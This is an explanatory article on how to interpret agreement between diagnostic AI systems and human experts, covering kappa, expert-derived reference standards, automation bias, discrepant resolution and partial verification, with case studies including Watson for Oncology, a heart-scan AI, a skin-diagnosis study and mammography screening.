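# What agreement between AI and human experts shows in medical diagnosis and scientific discovery

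## What does it mean for an AI and an expert to agree?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems read medical images, suggest diagnoses and propose scientific hypotheses, and people often judge them by how well their conclusions match those of human experts. The usual measure is agreement, also called concordance, which is the share of cases on which the AI and the expert give the same answer. Agreement is easy to measure because researchers can count matches without knowing the right answer. For the same reason, high agreement does not by itself show that either the AI or the expert is right.

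Suppose a radiologist and an AI program both report a probable tumour on a patient's chest scan. Their agreement may confirm the diagnosis, as the patient will probably assume, but it could have come about in several ways. The scan may show a tumour that any competent reader would find, or a scar that looks like a tumour to both of them. The radiologist may have seen the AI's output before deciding, or the developers may have trained the AI on the opinions of radiologists who make the same mistake. The agreement looks the same in all these cases. To tell them apart, we need to know how often each reader is right on scans like this one, whether the two tend to be wrong on the same scans, and whether either saw the other's answer.

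### Three situations that share a name

Researchers speak of agreement in at least three settings, and a match means something different in each.

In a validation study, developers run an AI on stored cases that experts have already labelled, and report how often its output matches the labels. They treat the labels as correct, so if the experts are wrong about a case and the AI is right, the AI's answer counts as an error.

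When a clinician and an AI each diagnose a patient whose condition is not yet known for certain, neither answer is the standard for judging the other. How much their agreement should raise confidence in the diagnosis depends partly on error correlation, which is how much more often they are both wrong on the same case than would be expected by chance.

In research, an AI and scientists agree when the AI is given an open problem and proposes a hypothesis the scientists had already reached. There is usually only one match to interpret, rather than several hundred cases. The range of possible answers is also much wider than "tumour" or "no tumour", so a match by luck is less likely. Data leakage is a more serious worry than luck, because the answer, or most of it, may already have been in the AI's training data or in the material the scientists gave it. Even when both favour a hypothesis, scientists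 still need to test it by experiment.

### Right answers and matching answers

To measure how often an AI or an expert is right, a study needs a reference standard. This is whatever the study treats as the correct answer, such as a biopsy result, later follow-up or the judgment of a panel of experts. For example, if an AI reads 100 scans and each case has a biopsy result, the study can count how many of the AI's readings match the biopsies.

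| | Biopsy finds disease | Biopsy finds no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| AI clears the scan | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of cases in which an AI or expert gives the true answer, whether or not anyone else agrees. In this example, the AI's accuracy is (16 + 76) / 100, or 92%. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears, is 76 out of 80, or 95%. Studies of diagnosis normally report sensitivity and specificity separately because an AI can be 92% accurate and still miss one in five people with the disease, as this one does.

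Suppose instead that the columns hold a radiologist's readings and every number stays the same. The 92% is now the rate at which the AI and the radiologist agree. The four scans in the lower left are now scans on which the radiologist saw disease and the AI did not, and either could be right. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, reserves the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard. For other comparisons, it calls the results of the same calculations "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement".

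The guidance includes a worked example of how agreement can hide errors, in which two tests agree on 211 of 220 people (95.9%). A reference standard shows that both tests are wrong on seven of the 211, and that both missed the disease in six of those seven. If an AI and an expert share an error like this, the result is a false confirmation, in which the AI's answer supports the expert's wrong one.

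Sending only the disagreements to a better test is called discrepant resolution, and the FDA advises against using it to revise the results. In the 220-person example, it raises the apparent agreement to 99.5% but leaves all seven shared errors uncorrected. Settling the disagreements by coin toss would also raise the figure, because cases can only move from disagreement into agreement. To measure accuracy, investigators have to check at least some of the matching cases as well. A hospital that reviews only the scans on which its radiologists and its AI differ will likewise miss the errors they share.

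### Correcting for chance

Some matches would occur even if both readers were guessing. Kappa, a statistic in wide use in medicine, corrects agreement for the amount expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the table compares an AI with a radiologist, each flags 20% of scans and clears 80%. If they did so at random, both would flag the same scan 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of the time and both would clear it 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% of the time, so they would agree on 68% of scans by chance. They actually agree on 92%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

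Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) point out in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* that kappa is easier to grasp through disagreement. The two readers above disagree on 8% of scans, a quarter of the 32% expected by chance. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%, which gives a kappa of 0.69. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for that kappa is wide, running from 0.38 to 1.00. Kappa can't be calculated for a single match, such as the one for the patient with the chest scan, because the formula gives zero divided by zero.

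Experts do not always agree well with each other either. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested an AI tool on X-rays of dogs. Between 10 and 13 radiologists had labelled each image independently, and the researchers counted a finding as truly present if at least half had marked it. The radiologists' agreement with each other was 0.44 on a version of kappa for multiple readers. The researchers had deliberately favoured images on which the radiologists disagreed, so agreement would be higher on ordinary cases.

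### When the disease is rare

When few people have a disease, raw agreement can overstate how well an AI and an expert agree on who has it. Suppose a radiologist flags 4 of 100 screening scans, the AI flags 3, and only one scan is on both lists. Both clear 94 scans, so they agree on 95%, but they agree on only one of the six scans that at least one of them flagged. Chance agreement is 0.04 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.932, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.95 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932), or about 0.26. An AI that cleared every scan unread would also reach 95% agreement with a radiologist who flags 5 in 100, but its kappa would be 0.

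Kappa can still mislead, because it depends on how common the disease is. The AI in the table has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Suppose these stay the same, as does the number of people with the disease (20), but the number without it rises from 80 to 1,980. The AI's agreement with biopsy then rises from 92% to about 95%, while kappa falls from 0.75 to 0.22. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a scenario in which agreement is high and kappa is negative.

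*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out critics' explanation for this. Kappa is calculated as if readers were guessing at fixed rates, so it doesn't account for two experts both clearing a healthy scan because they can see that it is healthy. A low kappa on a rare disease may therefore reflect poor readers, or decent readers and very few sick patients. It is safest to look at the four counts themselves, which the FDA recommends that studies report in full.

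*Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians with EchoGo Pro, an AI that analyses ultrasound images of the heart under stress for signs of coronary artery disease. The data came from 854 patients in PROTEUS, a British randomised trial. Clinician and AI both gave a positive result for 38 patients and a negative one for 474. They disagreed on 113 patients, with the clinician alone giving a positive result for 77 and the AI alone for 36.

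Mahdavi and colleagues report agreement of 60%, or 512 of all 854 patients. That total includes 222 whose scans the AI rejected for poor image quality and a few others whose scans the clinicians found inconclusive. Among the 625 patients with two definite answers, agreement works out at 82% and kappa at about 0.30. Agreement on positive results also depends on whose positives are used as the denominator. The AI flagged 33% of the patients whom clinicians called positive, while clinicians agreed with 51% of the AI's positive results.

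The clinicians and the AI were also answering slightly different questions. The clinicians looked for abnormal movement of the heart wall under stress, while the AI estimated the risk that a coronary artery had narrowed by 70% or more. Some of the 113 disagreements may come from that difference, with no error on either side. Any published percentage of agreement depends on what someone decided to count as the same answer.

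### Who saw what first

An independent reading is made before seeing the other judge's answer, while an assisted reading is made after seeing the AI's answer or with it on the screen. Both can produce the same percentage of matches, but they are very different as evidence. If a radiologist adopts the AI's answer every time, agreement is 100%. If the AI is right on 90% of scans, so is the radiologist, and a patient who receives two matching reports has in effect received one opinion. A radiologist who reads the scan first and reaches the same answer adds evidence, though how much depends on whether the two tend to make the same errors.

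Fogliato and colleagues tested this difference with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. One group saw the AI's output together with the image. The other recorded provisional answers before seeing the output, and could then revise them. The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. So part of the other group's higher agreement came from seeing the AI's output before answering. Although the AI was more accurate than the participants, seeing its output from the start helped them only marginally, because they also adopted its mistakes.

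Recording an answer before seeing the AI's shows what the expert thought unaided, and in this experiment it took no extra time. But when the AI contradicted them, the radiologists who did this rarely changed their minds and were less inclined to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

Many studies of AI in clinical use lack such a record or do not report it. Under the heart-scan trial's protocol (Woodward, Bajre and colleagues, *PROTEUS Study*, 2023), clinicians received the AI report to use while they interpreted the images. The 82% agreement therefore describes assisted readings. The clinicians and the AI might have agreed less often if the clinicians had interpreted the images without the report.

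Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. The term comes from aviation research, notably *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), which studied pilots in highly automated cockpits. The bias leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses something the machine did not flag. For example, in a flight simulation that Skitka describes in *Automation*, students missed an average of 2.44 of six unannounced events with an automated monitor and 0.18 without one.

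Both forms inflate agreement. A radiologist who accepts the AI's false alarm adds a match to the count, and so does one who misses a tumour because the AI raised no alarm. Omission errors are harder to notice afterwards, because the only trace is a scan that both the AI and the radiologist called normal. Long use of an aid may also cause deskilling, a loss of unaided ability, and then even a reading made before the AI's answer appears would be a weaker check on that answer.

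## If experts supply the correct answers, what does a high agreement score show?

Many validation studies have no biopsy or later follow-up to compare the AI with. Their reference standard is the label, or diagnosis, that experts gave each scan or slide, so an AI's score rises when it repeats the experts' mistakes.

### How opinions become labels

The cheapest way to get the correct answers is to have one expert label every case. The labels then reflect that expert's habits, including any regular mistakes. An AI trained on the same person's labels will learn those mistakes and be scored as correct when it repeats them. The finished labels also don't show which cases the expert found hard.

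Developers can instead collect several independent labels for each case and keep the most common one. Voting works well when readers' errors are independent. If three such readers are each right on 90% of yes-or-no cases, at least two of them are right on 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%. If all three err on the same cases, the majority is right on only 90%. Voting can lower accuracy on cases that mislead most readers. If three readers each independently have a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 35% of the time. The majority label also doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous or two to one.

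A third method is adjudication, in which experts label the cases independently and then discuss the ones they disagree on. The discussion may bring out a detail that one expert missed, or the most senior expert may simply prevail, and the final label doesn't show which happened. The experts usually don't discuss the cases they agree on, so any mistake they all made at the start goes into the reference standard.

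Some diagnoses may not have a single right answer. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors diagnose partly by counting plasma cells in bone marrow. The World Health Organization's criteria set a threshold of 10%, but plasma cells can look anywhere from normal to highly abnormal, and experienced haematologists disagree about the borderline ones. If one haematologist counts 48 plasma cells among 500 cells and another counts 52, only the second count puts the patient above the threshold.

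Gitau thinks neither haematologist is simply wrong, because each applies a slightly different version of a professional convention that nobody has fully written down. A majority vote hides that a cell was borderline, and merging data from several hospitals mixes their local conventions and leaves no record of the differences. An AI that matches 94% of such labels has learned the convention well, but that doesn't mean it is right about 94% of patients. Gitau recommends keeping the disagreement in the data, for example by recording a cell as 60% likely to be a plasma cell.

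The argument is most convincing for categories that doctors created by dividing a continuum. It is weaker for questions such as whether a tumour has spread, which have a factual answer that all the experts can miss. Most sets of medical labels probably contain both kinds of case, and an agreement score combines them.

### How much experts disagree

The best-known measurements of agreement among experts come from breast pathology. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), a panel of three internationally recognised pathologists independently diagnosed 240 biopsies. They were unanimous on 180, or 75%, and settled the rest by discussion. Then 115 practising pathologists from eight US states each read 60 of the same slides, without seeing anyone else's answers. Of their 6,900 readings, 75.3% matched the panel's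 diagnosis.

| Panel's diagnosis | Same diagnosis | More serious diagnosis | Less serious diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, without atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer) | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

Elmore and colleagues deliberately chose relatively difficult specimens, included far more atypia than a laboratory would normally see, and gave participants only one slide per case. Agreement in everyday practice is therefore likely to be higher than 75%. The 48% agreement on atypia does not depend on the number of atypia cases, although the choice of hard specimens may have lowered it.

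Pathologists do not always agree with themselves either. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast material twice, six months apart. They repeated their diagnosis in 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of cases with atypia.

A participant who differed from the panel was not necessarily mistaken. In 17 of the 240 cases, the panel was split at first and then settled on a diagnosis other than the one most participants gave. An AI that always gave the participants' most common answer would lose seven percentage points of agreement with the panel on those cases alone, and the study doesn't show whether those answers were wrong. Researchers use consensus labels like these to develop AI. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation* also used the consensus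 of three pathologists on 240 breast slides as its reference standard.

Since experts disagree so much, some researchers compare an AI's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. In *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025) had seven physicians read 360 medical dialogues and list three possible diagnoses for each. They then divided the AI's average agreement with the physicians by the physicians' average agreement with one another. A result above 1 means the AI agrees with the physicians more than they agree with each other, and the best language models scored 1 or higher.

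Dividing the AI's rate of agreement with physicians by the physicians' rate of agreement with each other makes the comparison fairer, because an AI can't be expected to match seven people who don't match each other. But a ratio above 1 is easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose that in every case 60% of physicians give the most common answer and the others all give different answers. Two physicians then agree 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. An AI that always gives the most common answer agrees with a physician 60% of the time, so its ratio is 0.60 / 0.36, or about 1.7. It would get the same ratio even if the most common answer were wrong in every case.

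### How far the AI's accuracy can be from the experts'

For yes-or-no questions, we can use algebra to work out how much we can learn from an agreement score. Let p be the share of cases where the experts' labels are right, a the share where the AI is right, b the share where both are right, and c the share where the AI agrees with the experts' labels.

With only two possible answers, the AI and the experts agree when both are right or both are wrong. At least one of them is right on p + a − b of the cases, so both are wrong on 1 − p − a + b. Adding the cases on which both are right gives

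c = 1 − p − a + 2b

The score c is known, and an earlier study may have estimated p, but b is unknown unless someone checks the answers. However, b cannot be larger than either p or a. Putting b = a into the equation gives the AI's lowest possible accuracy, p − (1 − c), and putting b = p gives the highest, p + (1 − c). The AI's accuracy therefore lies within 1 − c of the experts' accuracy.

Suppose the experts are right on 90% of cases and the AI agrees with them on 90%. The AI's accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. It is 100% if the AI is right every time it disagrees with the experts, and 80% if it repeats all their errors and adds as many of its own. The table compares four AIs with the same experts on 100 cases, of which the experts get 90 right.

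| AI | Cases it gets right | Cases on which it matches the experts | Cases on which both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Copies every expert label | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong on 10 cases that the experts get right | 90 | 80 | 0 |
| Wrong on the experts' 10 errors and 10 more | 80 | 90 | 10 |

A developer who ranked these systems by agreement would put the copier first and the perfect AI in a tie for second with the least accurate of the four.

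The AI and the experts can both be right only on cases the experts labeled correctly, so if the AI's agreement score is higher than the labels' accuracy, the excess must come from shared errors. For example, an AI that agrees with 95% of labels that are 90% accurate is repeating the experts' mistakes on at least 5% of cases. When the score is close to the labels' accuracy, a further rise may mean that the AI is getting better at predicting the experts' answers but no better at diagnosis.

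In the FDA's example, two tests gave matching results for 211 of 220 people, an agreement rate of 95.9%. The older test was right on only 205 people, so both tests must have been wrong on at least six of the matches, and they were in fact wrong on seven. The new test was better, with 212 correct results, but nobody could have learned that from the agreement rate.

With more than two possible answers, the equation no longer holds, because two readers can both be wrong and still disagree. The limit of 1 − c still holds, because at most one of them can be right when they differ. This limit is useful mainly when agreement is very high. At 99% agreement, the AI is at most one percentage point more or less accurate than the experts, so if there is good independent evidence that the experts are accurate, the AI must be accurate too. At 75%, roughly the level in the breast study, the limit is 25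 points in either direction.

### Why the FDA speaks of "percent agreement"

When a study compares a test with an imperfect expert or an older test, the FDA's terms for the results are "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", not sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity covers only people who have the disease. Positive percent agreement instead covers everyone the expert called diseased, which includes healthy people the expert misjudged and leaves out patients the expert missed.

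The FDA's guidance gives the practical reason for not reporting agreement as "sensitivity". Agreement will be poor if a new test is much better than the comparison, or if the comparison is good and the new test is bad. No statistical method can distinguish these cases using only the table of matches. A manufacturer who reported the result as "sensitivity" would be claiming to have distinguished them.

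Reporting the two figures separately also shows weaknesses that a single percentage hides. In one of the FDA's examples, a new test agrees with the comparison on 96.5% of 572 people but is positive for only 67.8% of those who were positive on the comparison. Both figures also depend on which patients are in the study. In the 220-person example, the two tests agree on 88% of people with the disease and 98% of people without it. With four times as many healthy people in the study, positive percent agreement falls from 90.9% to 76.8%, although neither test has changed.

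The FDA's guidance allows a panel of experts to construct a reference standard where none exists, and a study can then report sensitivity and specificity against it. The FDA asks that the panel create the standard independently of the new test's results and that the test's label describe it clearly. The panel's errors still affect the reported figures, but readers of the label can see that the standard came from a panel.

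### Estimating accuracy without a perfect standard

Since the 1970s, statisticians have tried to estimate the accuracy of several imperfect readers from the pattern of their answers. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, began by comparing the number of unknowns with the data available. Two tests given to one group of patients produce four counts, which amount to three independent proportions. These are too few to determine a unique solution for the five unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the share of patients who have the disease.

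Hui and Walter solved this by giving both tests to a second group in which the disease is either more common or less common than in the first. For example, one group could be patients at a referral hospital and the other people at a screening clinic. The second group adds three proportions but only one unknown, the share of that group who have the disease. That makes six proportions and six unknowns, so the equations can be solved. The method assumes that each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups. This assumption can easily fail, because a referral hospital tends to see more advanced disease, which is easier to detect.

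*Maximum likelihood estimation of observer error-rates using the EM algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for cases where several doctors assess the same patients. The method starts with a guess at each patient's true condition, such as the majority opinion. It uses these guesses to estimate how often each doctor makes each kind of error, then recalculates the patients' probable conditions, giving more weight to the doctors who seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until the answers stop changing. AI developers use methods derived from this one to combine labels from many people.

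In their standard form, both methods assume that readers err independently once the patient's true condition is fixed. Under that assumption, two readers who often agree must both be accurate, because independent errors seldom coincide. An AI trained on experts' labels may well violate this assumption. In the earlier example, experts are right on 90% of cases and an AI agrees with them on 90%. If their errors were independent, the agreement rate c would equal pa + (1 − p)(1 − a), where p is the experts' accuracy and a is the AI's, and the AI's accuracy would be 100%. But if the AI shares all the experts' errors, it could be right on only 80% of cases. At 95% agreement, the formula gives an impossible accuracy of 106%, so there it is at least clear that the assumption is false.

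More elaborate models allow for some correlation between errors, but investigators have to choose what form it takes. The FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well yet give very different estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It advises investigators who use such models to report results for a range of them.

Investigators can estimate the AI's accuracy more reliably by obtaining the true answer for part of the sample. Suppose an AI and a radiologist agree on 900 of 1,000 scans. Investigators check all 100 disagreements and find the AI right on 60. They also check 90 randomly chosen matches and find both readers wrong on nine. This suggests that about 90 of the 900 matches are shared errors, so the AI's accuracy is about (810 + 60) / 1,000 = 87%. If the investigators had assumed that all the matches were correct, they would have reported 96%.

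Even without any true answers, checking for consistency can rule out some claims. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, lists every score that a group of readers could have and discards those that contradict the counts of their answers. The method needs no assumption about independence.

Suppose an AI flags 10 of 100 scans as showing tumours and a radiologist flags 40. At least one of these two readers must fail to exceed 70% accuracy either at detecting tumours or at clearing healthy scans. With 10 flags, the AI can detect more than 70% of tumours only if there are at most 14 tumours. With 60 clearances, the radiologist can clear more than 70% of healthy scans only if there are at most 85 healthy scans. Those limits allow for only 99 of the 100 scans, so both readers can't meet both standards, but we can't tell from this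 calculation which reader falls short.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the accuracy of the panel in the breast study. Its three members disagreed on 60 of 240 cases. Assuming each case had a correct diagnosis, at least one member was wrong in each of those 60. That makes at least 60 errors in 720 readings, so their average accuracy before discussion was at most 91.7%. Corrada-Emmanuel proposes that every study whose reference standard came from experts who disagreed should report such a limit.

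The panel's unanimous agreement on 180 cases sets no minimum for its accuracy, because the members could be right on all of them or on none. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that disagreement between two readers proves at least one of them is wrong somewhere, while complete agreement is consistent with any level of accuracy.

### Watson for Oncology and the tumour board

IBM sold Watson for Oncology as an aid to choosing cancer treatments. Its history shows how much a concordance figure depends on the way agreement is counted. According to The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, the program analysed more than 100 attributes of a patient and sorted treatments into green for "recommended", amber for "for consideration" and red for "not recommended".

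*Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's recommendations with those of a tumour board, a group of specialists who decide on treatment together, at a cancer centre in Bengaluru, India. Several of the researchers worked for IBM. The study covered 638 breast cancers that the board had considered between 2014 and 2016, and reported that Watson and the board agreed on 93% of them.

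Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, broke the figure down. Watson's "recommended" treatment matched the board's original choice in 46% of cases. The researchers also counted a match if the board's choice appeared anywhere among the "for consideration" treatments, which raised the figure to 73%. Their paper did not give the length of that second list. If it contained ten treatments, the board's choice would often appear on it by chance.

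Agreement rose from 73% to 93% when the board reconsidered the cases on which it had differed from Watson. The researchers asked it to do this, without showing it Watson's answers, because treatments and guidelines had changed since 2014. That was a fair reason, but the board did not reconsider the cases on which it had agreed with Watson, although its opinion might have changed on some of those as well. The number of matches could therefore only stay the same or rise, as in the discrepant resolution that the FDA advises against.

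The first comparison produced about 466 matches and 172 disagreements. The board then reviewed the disagreements, and about 128 of them became matches. If it had also reviewed the 466 matches and changed its mind on one in ten, the final figure would have been about 86%. Coiera concluded that only the first comparison was trustworthy.

Public accounts made the result look simpler than it was. When IBM announced an early version, it emphasized the 90% but also gave the 73%. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, reported the 90% together with agreement of 80% for cancers that had not spread and 45% for cancers that had. Weighted by the number of patients in each group, those two rates average about 73%, not 90%, so they evidently come from the comparison made before the second review.

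Two oncology trainees also did part of the work credited to Watson. They read each patient's file and entered the relevant facts by hand, and nobody tested whether they would have entered the same facts as each other. The study excluded several rarer types of breast cancer that Watson had not been trained on.

At other hospitals the figures varied widely. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports agreement for 66.9% of 175 patients at a hospital in Wenzhou, China. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports agreement for 91% of 250 patients at a hospital in Shanghai. Some of that gap may come from differences in the patients or in how the researchers counted agreement. Local practice probably also explains some of it, since two competent teams may treat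 the same cancer differently.

None of these percentages measures whether patients did better on Watson's advice. A board and a program can choose the same poor treatment, and when they disagree, the program's choice may be better. In 2022 IBM sold the data and analytics business of Watson Health, the division behind the product, to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

### Heart scans that the AI would not read

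Watson's agreement figures rose because the researchers widened the definition of a match. Mahdavi and colleagues report 82% agreement between the heart-scan program EchoGo Pro and clinicians for patients who had a definite answer from both. Agreement falls to 60% when the total includes scans without a definite answer, most of which the AI had rejected.

The FDA advises against discarding unclear results and suggests calculating agreement twice, counting them first as positive and then as negative. Clinicians called 153 of the 854 scans positive and 691 negative. If scans the AI rejected count as positive, the AI agreed with the clinicians on 76 of the positives (50%) and 474 of the negatives (69%). If they count as negative, it agreed on 38 of the positives (25%) and 655 of the negatives (95%). The first calculation suits a clinic that sends every patient with a rejected scan for further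 tests, and the second suits one that takes no further action.

Agreement was also lower among sicker patients. When both gave a definite answer, the AI and the clinicians agreed on 72% of patients already known to have coronary artery disease and 84% of the others. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest this is because the AI is given only the images, while clinicians also know the patient's history. They may be right, but some of the gap could have a simpler explanation. Two imperfect tests often agree less about people who have a disease than about people who don't, as in the FDA's example, so agreement will tend to be lower in any group with more disease.

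The comparison has no reference standard, so it cannot show whether the clinician or the AI was right when they differed. Mahdavi and colleagues note that counting patients as positive whenever either the clinician or the AI classified them as positive would raise the number of positives from 153 to 189, and might find more people at risk. The 36 extra positives could equally be false alarms.

In a separate survey, 61 British cardiologists described what they would do if an AI contradicted them. Their most common answers were to order more tests, ask a colleague or review the patient's records. If doctors do this in practice, they won't be prompted to make these extra checks when they and the AI make the same error.

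### Twenty-one skin cases

*Modeling Expert–AI Diagnostic Alignment via Immutable Inference Snapshots* (Panagoulias, Tsichrintzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a concordance of 100%. A language model that can interpret images wrote a report on each of 21 skin conditions from photographs, giving a leading diagnosis and some alternatives. A physician then confirmed, removed or added diagnoses, and the researchers compared the edited report with the saved original.

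The AI and the physician gave identical leading diagnoses in 15 of 21 cases (71.4%). Accepting similar wording added no matches. In five more cases, one side's leading diagnosis appeared among the other's alternatives. In the last case, they shared only an alternative diagnosis. All 21 cases count as matches under the study's broadest measure, "comprehensive" concordance, which requires only that at least one diagnosis in the AI's report resemble one in the physician's.

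This is sensible in one respect, because doctors often work with a short list of possibilities, and an AI that puts the right one second has done better than one that leaves it out. But the broadest definition doesn't distinguish a harmless change of order from a dangerous one. If the AI ranked a harmless mole first and melanoma last, and the physician moved melanoma to the top, the case would count as full agreement.

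A match by luck is also likely. If two readers each picked three diagnoses at random from the same ten, they would share at least one 71% of the time. The study judged resemblance by spelling. On common measures of spelling similarity, "basal cell carcinoma" and "squamous cell carcinoma" would pass the study's threshold of 0.60, although they are different cancers.

The larger problem is that the physician started from the AI's own text. Under the broadest definition of a match, the two disagreed only if the physician deleted everything the AI had suggested and wrote something unrelated. Any diagnosis the physician left in place counted as a match, whether they agreed with it or were just in a hurry. The FDA's guidance rejects comparisons like this, where the new test's result helps form the answer it is judged against, because they tend to overestimate agreement.

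With only 21 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 100% result runs from 83.9% to 100%, and that interval reflects only the chance involved in which cases were included. The result may also depend on who was editing, since one physician kept the AI's leading diagnosis in 13 of 16 cases and the other in two of five. The paper also gives inconsistent figures, with 21 complete pairs of reports in one place and 19 in another, and both 23.8% and 36.8% as the share of cases with reordered diagnoses.

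Panagoulias and colleagues saved the AI's first answer, which many systems overwrite, so researchers can study how physicians edit these reports. To measure agreement between two opinions, they would also have needed to record the physician's diagnosis before the physician saw the AI's report.

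## Which evidence shows that a diagnostic AI is right without relying on expert opinion?

The main alternatives to expert labels are tissue diagnosis, follow-up and randomised trials that record what happens to patients. All three involve some human judgement, but each adds information that neither the expert nor the AI had when reading the scan, whereas an expert label usually adds only another opinion about the same image.

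### What a biopsy can settle

When a radiologist and an AI both report a tumour, a pathologist can examine the tissue itself in a biopsy. If both mistook a scar for a tumour, the pathologist will normally see the scar. How reliable a biopsy is depends on the disease. Elmore and colleagues found that pathologists agree far more often about invasive breast cancer than about atypia, so a biopsy is a much stronger check on an AI that detects invasive cancer than on one that sorts borderline cells.

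A biopsy can't show whether a cancer would ever have caused harm. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that the woman would never have known about them, and finding one is called over-detection. It is still cancer under the microscope, so the biopsy confirms the AI's answer even if the woman gains nothing from the diagnosis.

Doctors also biopsy only people suspected of having the disease, so if the radiologist and the AI both clear a patient, there is usually no biopsy.

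### When both readers miss the same cancers

Suppose a radiologist and an AI each read the scans of 1,000 people, 10 of whom have cancer. Both flag the same 30 people, including 8 with cancer, and clear the other 970, including 2 with cancer. Doctors biopsy the 30 and send the 970 home. Doctors find the two missed cancers later, when they cause symptoms.

| Each reader's results | After the biopsies | After follow-up |
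|---|---|---|
| Known cancers | 8 | 10 |
| Cancers found | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 80% |
| Specificity | 97.8% | 97.8% |

Statisticians call this problem partial verification. Investigators learn the true condition of only some of the people tested, and the test results determine which ones. This inflates sensitivity but hardly affects specificity, because two undetected cancers make little difference among 970 people.

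Checking a random sample of the cases on which both readers agree is little help here because shared errors are rare. If doctors biopsied 90 of the 970 people whom both readers cleared, they would have an 82% chance of finding neither of the two cancers in that group. A biopsy would also be hard to justify for someone with a normal scan.

Partial verification can also make an AI look worse than it is. Suppose researchers run an AI on stored scans from patients who had a biopsy only if a radiologist suspected cancer. The radiologist found eight cancers and missed two. The AI flags seven of those eight and one of the two that the radiologist missed. If the researchers count only cancers confirmed by biopsy, the radiologist scores 8 out of 8 and the AI 7 out of 8, and the cancer that only the AI flagged counts as a false alarm. Once follow-up reveals the two missed cancers, both score 8 out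 of 10.

Real screening data include shared misses of this kind. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed seven studies of AI on stored mammograms (breast X-rays). In a Spanish study of 15,987 mammograms, the original screening had found 98 cancers, and 15 more appeared over the next two years. The AI missed 13 of those 15 and none of the 98, so its sensitivity was 100% for cancers found at screening but 88.5% for all 113. To reach that 88.5%, it had to flag about 28% of the mammograms.

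Of the six studies in the review that reported sensitivity and specificity, two counted only cancers found at screening, so their figures omit any cancer that both the AI and the original radiologists missed.

Researchers can reduce the problem by letting the AI send patients for further assessment. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when no radiologist had flagged it. A cancer that only the AI had spotted could then be biopsied, though one that both the AI and the radiologists had missed still could not.

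### Cancers that appear between screenings

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, often because the woman has noticed a lump. Neither the radiologist nor the AI selects the women in this group, so it includes cancers that both missed. Biopsies done after screening leave those cancers out.

Counts of women who later develop symptoms also help to distinguish useful detection from over-detection. Finding cancers that would never have caused symptoms raises a screening programme's detection rate but doesn't reduce these counts. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. These rates don't show whether the extra cancers were dangerous ones caught early or harmless ones.

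*AI software as a third reader* reports that the German screening programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, although two radiologists read each mammogram. It also reports that Transpara, a widely studied AI for mammograms, correctly classifies most cancers found at screening but only about half of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. A test that leaves out interval cancers will therefore make Transpara look more sensitive than it is.

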